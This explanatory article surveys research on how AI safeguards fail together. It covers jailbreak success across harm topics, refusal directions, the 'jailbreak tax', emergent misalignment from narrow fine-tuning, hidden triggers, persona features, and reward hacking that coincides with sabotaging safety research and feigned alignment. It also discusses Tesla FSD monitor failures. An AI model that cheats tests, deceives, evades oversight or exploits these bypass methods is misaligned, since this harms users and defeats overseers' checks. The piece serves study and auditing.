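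Hadeliya and colleagues measured ordinary ability alongside safety, which Lu and colleagues did not. As GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability on longer inputs, refusals rose in GPT-4.1-nano but fell in Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4 Fast still did not become more effective at harmful tasks, because its ability to complete them also collapsed. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost much less ability, dropping only 10 points on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmful tasks rose as the filler grew to 50,000 tokens, possibly because it refused slightly less often and could still do the work.

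## Refusals: when one harmful request gets through

Compression and long inputs can change a model's refusals by accident, but a jailbreak is written to get around safety training. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that gets the company's office assistant to help with fraud. The company will want to know whether the same jailbreak would work for requests about weapons or harassment, and whether the answers would be any good.

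A simple argument predicts that it would work on every topic:

1. A model's refusals on different topics depend on one internal mechanism.
2. The jailbreak works by disabling that mechanism.
3. A jailbreak that works on one topic will therefore work on the others.

If this is right, the jailbreak is a common cause, like a flood that stops both pumps, and one success should raise the estimated probability that it works on other topics almost to 1. This conclusion also requires that nothing outside the model, such as a separate filter for biology questions, treats the topics differently.

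### Do refusals share a mechanism?

The idea of a single refusal mechanism owes much to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). As a model reads a request, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. Arditi and colleagues averaged these numbers separately for harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from a model's internal activity largely disabled refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

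But an average over many topics can hide differences between them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model they tested, and mixtures of these directions also controlled refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three small models. These included refusals of hate speech and help with crime, as well as of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

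Removing a direction is closer to what a jailbreak would have to do, and it gave a different result. Removing the hate-speech direction ended only 0.4% to 19% of refusals in a mixed set of requests, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds ended 70% to 87%. Refusals therefore seem to share a common mechanism but also have parts specific to each kind, and a jailbreak that affected only a specific part would not carry over to other kinds. The results are not entirely consistent, however, because Joad and colleagues also report that removing a general safety direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests but ended only 2% to 14% of refusals in the mixed set.

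Models also have the information they would need to treat topics differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify ten harm topics from the same internal state that yields a single refusal score. The classifier ranked a request on a given topic above one on other topics 89% to 97% of the time. This doesn't show that refusals use the information, and testers can't assume that all models work alike. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusals depended on harm in two of the four models and on broader moral content in a third, and the fourth was unclear.

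There is less evidence that jailbreaks disable a shared mechanism. Arditi and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, which someone typing a request can't do directly. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that separated recognizing harm from refusing. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal even though the model still recognized the harm. Such a jailbreak could plausibly work on many topics, whereas one that keeps the model from recognizing the harm might work only on topics that are easy to disguise.

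The most direct support comes from an older model that accepts images, LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) measured how its internal activity differed between jailbroken and refused requests in one harm category. A defense based on that difference also worked on four categories that had played no part in the measurement. (Training can have similarly broad effects: Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that models trained to comply in one harm category complied in nearly all the others.)

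### Success rates by topic

If jailbreaks bypass a safeguard that all topics share, rates of unsafe answers should differ less between topics under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open models 24 harmful requests on each of eleven topics, first plainly and then with eleven known jailbreaks. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the topics.

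| Topic | Plain request | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

The worst of the eleven topics had thirteen times the unsafe rate of the best on plain requests, but only about one and a half times the rate with jailbreaks. A topic's rate on plain requests also poorly predicted its rate with jailbreaks, with a correlation of about 0.5.

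This fits the argument, but averages can't show whether the same jailbreak succeeded on several topics, just as the office assistant's average scores couldn't show whether its tasks failed together. Three of the eight models also gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them, and Maple and colleagues could not establish why.

The scoring may also have made the topics look more alike. In a sample labeled by people, the automatic judge marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. That error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because every topic would then have a measured unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and not all do. But even a much lower rate of false alarms would raise the measured rates of the safest topics most, narrowing the gap between topics.

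*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found larger differences between topics. Pal tested 12 models on about 80 requests in each of five categories, with and without published jailbreaks. Jailbreaks raised the overall success rate in every model, from 1.8% to 12.6% in Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.8% to 70.8% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 76% of fraud requests and 53% of cybercrime requests, but only 25% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Phi-3.5-mini's rates were all between 19% and 30%. With about 80 requests per category, each category's rate has a margin of error of up to 11 points, which is too small to explain the differences in Qwen2.5-7B.

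Pal also compared the models' patterns of weakness across the five categories. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.97, and many were high, but five points are too few to estimate a correlation well. The usual method converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.9, z is 1.47, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.71 for n = 5. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.86, which converts back to 0.09 to 0.99 for r, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. Twelve models also make 66 pairs, and about one of those would have a correlation above 0.9 by chance even if no two models were related.

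Even a precise estimate would show only whether two models are weak on the same topics, but the company needs to know whether a jailbreak that gets fraud advice from one model will also get weapons advice from that same model.

The language of a request also affects how often models give unsafe answers. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers in English but gave them to an average of 13.7% of the translated requests. Llama 3.3 70B's unsafe rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. Changing the requests to refer to local groups, events or institutions lowered the unsafe rate of Apertus-70B from 13.0% to 6.0% but raised that of an 8-billion-parameter version from 10.1% to 12.2%. If the company's staff write in several languages, a test of fraud refusals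 in English is weak evidence about refusals in the other languages.

### Universal jailbreaks

Testers often look for a *universal jailbreak*, which works on a wide range of requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 harmful requests (75%) in any one of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosive threats, and cyberattacks.

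Breadth matters because an attacker with a serious project has many questions, and a universal jailbreak saves them from having to find a new way past the safeguards for each one. Breadth also makes the test more reliable, since a borderline request or a scoring error might explain one success but is unlikely to explain 54. A broad success also points the developer to a weakness in the safeguards themselves.

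In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by an expert. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the expert's 500, 231 were universal in at least one domain against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 against Grok 4.5. Most of the random jailbreaks that succeeded worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more.

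None of the 385 jailbreaks was universal in biology, not even those that worked on most requests in another domain. This result is closer to the conditional probability the company needs than any table of averages. But the automatic scoring missed about a third of true successes in biology. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. Missed successes can't be the full explanation, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks cleared the bar in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3.

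A model with no known universal jailbreak can still give many harmful answers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5. Together, the three Claude models in the study had confirmed failures in every category. The study's most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies, and Timm and colleagues had left such attacks out of their tests. The two results are compatible because many separate attacks can succeed without any one jailbreak working broadly.

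Timm and colleagues argue that a failure on biological weapons or cyberattacks suggests failures elsewhere, because developers have put the most effort into defending against those two threats. A good result in those areas is much weaker evidence about less protected topics. In 10 of Pal's 12 models, jailbreaks succeeded more often for both cybercrime and fraud than for either misinformation or weapons. The company can't conclude from its assistant's refusal to help with weapons that it will also refuse to help with fraud.

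### The jailbreak tax

A model that stops refusing may still give a wrong answer. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful requests on long inputs, but it also lost the ability to carry them out. Jailbreaks can have a similar effect. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure it in *The Jailbreak Tax*.

Judging whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes an expert, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's safety training would lead it to refuse. They used a matching set about subjects such as unicorns to check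 that strange wording alone was not causing the errors.

The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91% (the tax), so about 8% of the model's answers were right.

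The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% across the tests. When Nikolić and colleagues told the model to disregard its instruction to refuse, accuracy did not fall, so the instruction had not damaged the model. Jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes. The tax was not consistently lower for larger Llama models or higher for harder mathematics.

The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so the tax for mathematics is hard to compare with the tax for the four-option biology questions. If a jailbreak reduced Llama 3.1 70B to guessing, the tax would be 68% in biology but nearly 100% in mathematics.

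Jailbreaks can reduce accuracy much less in newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless questions, mostly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker might. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum length. With the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost just 2%.

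The disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues about model size may come from differences in the jailbreaks used. Many of those in the later study made the question hard to read, and Haiku often failed to decipher it. A more capable model has an advantage against these that it wouldn't have against every jailbreak.

The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the five models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small reasoning errors may accumulate over many steps, but they did not test this.

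A successful jailbreak therefore settles only the first factor in the probability of a correct harmful answer:

P(correct harmful answer) = P(model answers) × original accuracy × (1 − tax)

Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer 80% of the time, the model would originally have answered half of such questions correctly, and the jailbreak tax reduces that accuracy by 30%. The attacker then gets a correct answer 28% of the time. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but did not directly check whether they were correct, so their success rates mainly measure how often a jailbreak gets an answer.

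Developers can't treat the tax as a safeguard either. Zhu and colleagues advise them not to assume that a jailbroken model is less dangerous without testing that particular model, jailbreak and task. Their figures, like those of Nikolić and colleagues, come from harmless questions, so the loss on a harmful task could be larger or smaller.

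## Fine-tuning on one bad behaviour

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on chosen examples. It changes the model's weights, so it can affect everything the model does afterwards, whereas a jailbreak affects only the conversation in which someone uses it. A company might fine-tune its office assistant on a few thousand of its own contracts, expecting it to get better at contracts and otherwise stay the same. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model on one bad behavior can produce many others, which they called *emergent misalignment*. In this work, an answer is misaligned if it is hostile, harmful or deceptive when the user asked for nothing of the kind.

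### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. When asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Some praised Nazi ideology, some recommended crimes, and some argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

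An unmodified copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. Answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, so that garbled text from a damaged model would not raise the misalignment rate. The fine-tuned model answered each question without having written any code first, so the training was a common cause of the bad code and the hostile answers, and the answers weren't a cascade from the code.

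Four in five answers were still normal, and the researchers had selected the eight questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code and did not become broadly misaligned. Another learned to comply with harmful requests but did not become hostile on ordinary questions. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment can therefore each occur without the other, so a tester who checked only refusals could easily miss emergent misalignment.

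In the third and most informative control, models trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it, for instance to show to a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not only the code. Two models can therefore write the same insecure code and have very different probabilities of giving hostile answers.

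Later work weakens this control without overturning it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the plain questions. When they worded the questions as a request for class materials, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. In Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-parameter model, the class version gave no protection. After training on the class version, 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the unrequested insecure code.

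### Misbehavior behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) gives rates for a similar experiment. Saxena fine-tuned three open models on harmful medical advice. The training set contained no harmless examples, and every request in it ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. Saxena then asked the models the same eight general questions, with and without that instruction, and collected 50 answers to each.

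| Model | Misaligned answers without the trigger | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

This is an unusually clean case of a shared operating condition, because the weights and questions stayed the same and only the condition changed. Training created the fault, and the tag instruction triggers it across many topics. At Llama's rates, a tester who asked 20 questions would have about a 4% chance of seeing a misaligned answer without the trigger and a 94% chance with it.

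The same rates show how much one failure can reveal. Suppose the trigger happens to appear in one conversation in a hundred. Before any failure, the probability that an answer is misaligned is

0.01 × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0033

If an answer is misaligned, the probability that the trigger was present rises from 0.01 to 0.0013 / 0.0033, or about 0.40. The probability that a second question in the same format also gets a misaligned answer is then

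0.40 × 0.13 + 0.60 × 0.002 ≈ 0.053

which is 16 times higher than before. If the tester instead asks the second question without the trigger, the probability is 0.002, whatever happened the first time.

A tester can elicit misaligned answers without the trigger's exact wording. In one version of Qwen, the original trigger instruction produced misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, and two rewordings produced them 11.2% and 10.0% of the time. With some training subjects, more of the misbehavior also appeared without the trigger. After training on risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the trigger and 21% to 40% of the time with it.

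Any feature that the bad training examples share can become a trigger, even if nobody intended it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to answer as a Python string. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations nearly repaired a model trained only on insecure code, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python format, about ten times its rate on the plain questions.

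### Features that represent a character

One proposed explanation for the link between insecure code and Nazis is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their training text. A malicious character would slip a security flaw into someone's program, so training on such examples may strengthen the model's internal representation of that character, which would make the character's other behaviours more likely too.

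In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a representation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then tested each by *steering*, which means adding the feature to the model's activity or subtracting it.

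The most effective feature normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

Anthropic's *persona vectors* do a similar job with simpler mathematics. Like the refusal direction, each one is the difference between two averages of the model's activity, one with a trait and one without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers need only a written description of the trait to start with, and that steering with the vector can strengthen or weaken the trait. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), how far fine-tuning moves a model along such a vector correlates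 strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows. Developers can also use the vectors to flag suspicious data before training on it.

Steering is better evidence than correlation because it tests cause and effect, as planting an error did in the earlier cascade experiments. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models and made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

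Before fine-tuning a model on bad data, Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions in it, then removed them from its activity throughout training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equally large random set of directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which may be why nothing spread. The experiment therefore can't show that the directions are responsible for the spread in particular.

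Some researchers dispute that the model takes on a bad character. Tagade and Zhou (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, argue that training on bad data weakens the model's normal character without replacing it with a coherent new one. After such training, their models described themselves inconsistently and could barely recognize their own writing. Training the models to recognize it reduced misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) favours explaining the spread by the properties of the training data, without attributing characters to models.

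Wang and colleagues' own results are also evidence against a single cause. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. A feature connected with sarcasm did lead to factual errors. Different training sets strengthened different mixtures of these features, so an auditor who knows only that a model has become "misaligned" can't tell which behaviors to expect.

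Even so, measuring a feature can be more informative than waiting for failures, as measuring severity was for the office assistant. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers in their tests at that level. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

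### Learning to cheat on coding tests

In these experiments, researchers deliberately wrote or selected bad training data. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a failure that can arise in ordinary training. Developers often teach models to program by rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*.

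*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes experiments in which models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Anthropic's researchers then told the model, in its training instructions, that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Ordinary safety training was less reliable. It removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model had to carry out a task.

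Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately faulty tests. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, and did not rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat. When the instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models learned to cheat but were about as well aligned as those that hadn't. As with the class on computer security, the change in context affected the other failures but not the visible one.

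Models' statements about cheating were a poor predictor of how misaligned they became after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find bugs in tests. These models then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. After they learned to cheat, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not trained on the documents.

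Other attempts have given different results. Golechha and colleagues, who also reproduced the Anthropic study, found no measurable benefit from changing the instructions. A few months earlier, Wang and colleagues had trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to their main questions, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The new instructions can also become a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they put that instruction before the eight general questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

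### When the spread occurs and how far it reaches

A model can learn a narrow failure without the broad ones, but this isn't the usual result of training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment was easier to reach and more stable than the narrow failure alone. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for speeding up and slowing down training, but none taught risky financial advice with much less misalignment elsewhere. In most of their tests, misalignment grew as the model got better at imitating the bad examples. Stopping training early isn't a simple remedy, because Betley and colleagues found that learning to imitate the examples overlaps with learning the broader misalignment.

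The bad behaviour spread unevenly across questions, in a partly predictable way. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers would be afterwards. Superficial features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length accounted for most of the almost immediate improvement that a few good examples seemed to produce in misaligned models.

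Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the widest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehavior with 3,202 questions and prompts, leaving out any on the subject of the training data. Some misbehaviors were already common before fine-tuning, so they measured each increase as a share of the room left for it. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, then

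shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5. The table gives average shifts for five of the models and five of the behaviors.

| Model | Deception | Made-up facts | Agreeing with a user's errors or opinions | Dangerous content | Help with mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
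| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly changed otherwise. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its unusual design. Ministral's figures may overstate its misalignment, since it also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

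Domingues and colleagues also put Betley and colleagues' eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The share of misaligned answers predicted the average shift well but predicted poorly which behaviors had shifted. Among pairs of models with identical shares, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

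Larger models aren't consistently more susceptible. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* argues that they are, citing two studies that found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. Domingues and colleagues found slightly less in the larger model, with an average shift of 0.20 compared with 0.24 in the smaller one.

### What an auditor should expect

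Most of these experiments measure how often a model misbehaves after researchers have trained it on a known bad behavior. An auditor instead sees a bad behavior without knowing its cause. Suppose the company's office assistant writes code with a security flaw. The flaw may be an ordinary mistake, which would give little reason to expect hostility or deception. If one such flaw in ten (an invented figure) came from bad training examples, and those examples made 20% of answers to selected questions misaligned, the auditor should expect about 2% of answers to those questions to be misaligned. Evidence about the cause could change that estimate a great deal, so the auditor should look at the training data and the accompanying instructions before running a large set of tests.

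The next tests should resemble the situation in which the failure appeared. Dubiński and colleagues reported that wording the eight questions to resemble coding tasks raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65% in GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. The auditor can ask about health, money and people using the same template and system instructions as the request that produced the flawed code. This won't find every trigger, but it tests one suggested by the observed failure.

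Deception should be among the first behaviors to test. It shifted most in nine of Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets, and it increased in Wang and colleagues' cheating model even though they found nothing with their main questions. Help with mass-casualty weapons shifted least in nearly every model, so a good result on that behavior would be weak reassurance about the others.

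## Self-driving cars in glare and in a power cut

Some AI systems are backed up by a monitor that warns of trouble or a person who can take over. Like a nuclear plant's spare pump, this backup can fail from the same cause as the main system. US regulators suspect that glare and fog can cause failures in both Tesla's driving software and the monitor that should warn the driver. A power cut in San Francisco overloaded the staff who assist Waymo's driverless taxis, even though the cars could usually cross the darkened intersections.

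### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles most of the driving, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. FSD relies entirely on cameras. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began investigating four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the crashes killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

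By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, with the toll unchanged at one death and one injury. Three of the five additions came from the crash reports that carmakers must file, and two came from Tesla.

In 2024, the suspected defect was a failure to react properly to poor visibility. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it is a failure of the "degradation detection system", the monitor that should recognize when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In a companion notice with the same title, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, added two model years, and increased the number of vehicles covered from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an engineering analysis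 is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

### A monitor that depends on the same cameras

Tesla developed the monitor in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar. Radar detects objects with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much more easily than light does. Without it, both the driving software and the monitor seem to depend on the camera images. One version of the monitor is called "Legacy Vision Failsafe". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training data contained.

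A crash could therefore happen if glare washes out part of the image, so that FSD doesn't detect a slower car ahead, and the monitor, which evaluates the same image, doesn't detect the problem. FSD would then keep driving, and the driver would get no warning.

This fits what NHTSA found. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency doesn't make clear how many of these are among the nine.

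Two parts that use the same camera don't always fail together. Someone with fogged glasses may be unable to read a road sign but still knows that the glasses are foggy. Likewise, software can recognize that an image is almost entirely white, even if it can't find a car in it. Thin dust is probably harder to detect, because the image may look like an ordinary pale scene with an empty road. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, would help there, since an echo from a road that looks empty would suggest that the cameras had missed something.

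The danger depends on a conditional probability:

P(car missed and no warning) = P(car missed) × P(no warning | car missed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in glare FSD misses a car ahead once in every 1,000 encounters, and the monitor gives no warning in 5% of all encounters. If the two failures were independent, both would happen together once in 20,000 encounters. But if the monitor gives no warning in half of the encounters where FSD misses a car, both happen together once in 2,000. The beta-factor model corrects the same kind of error, wrongly assuming independence, for two pumps. The problem would not show up in the monitor's average record, because FSD detects the car in nearly all encounters.

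The driver is the last backup, and may not be independent either. A low sun can shine into the driver's eyes as well as the cameras. NHTSA also suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so a driver who isn't looking at the screen could easily miss it. The agency has asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers.

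### Tesla's position

Tesla's main answer is that drivers must supervise the system by staying attentive and intervening when necessary (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters). Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous.

NHTSA has compared this with 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It asks whether each statement implies that the system is more capable than it is. Drivers who believed the claim about whiteouts would have less reason to pay attention in the conditions where they most need to.

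Tesla also defends its reliance on cameras. In a post that appears in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk argued that cameras had improved so much that radar added more noise than useful signal. He also pointed out that people drive by sight. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed at the time. He thought ordinary radar would make the cars less safe. Electrek's editor replied that suitable radars were already available.

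Musk may be right that ordinary radar makes driving decisions worse. But even if radar is too noisy to steer by, the monitor could still use it to check whether the cameras have missed something large. The agency has asked Tesla for the background to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch what cameras miss. But the document isn't public, and its title is weak evidence of its findings.

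In April 2025 Tesla announced a technique called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If that is true, the technique removes one common cause of failure, but the crashes under investigation also involved fog and dust. The agency has asked which cars have the technique and what the results of Tesla's tests were.

### What nine crashes can show

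The nine crashes are good evidence that this failure can happen in ordinary traffic. Other cars with the same cameras and software presumably have the same weakness. But the crashes can't show how common the failure is, because a rate needs two numbers:

crash rate = crashes with FSD in poor visibility / miles driven with FSD in poor visibility

The top number is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla also reported some crashes late, including the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, which it reported on June 27, 2024. NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Hill and Parkinson (2026) point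 out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal records also limit what the public can learn.

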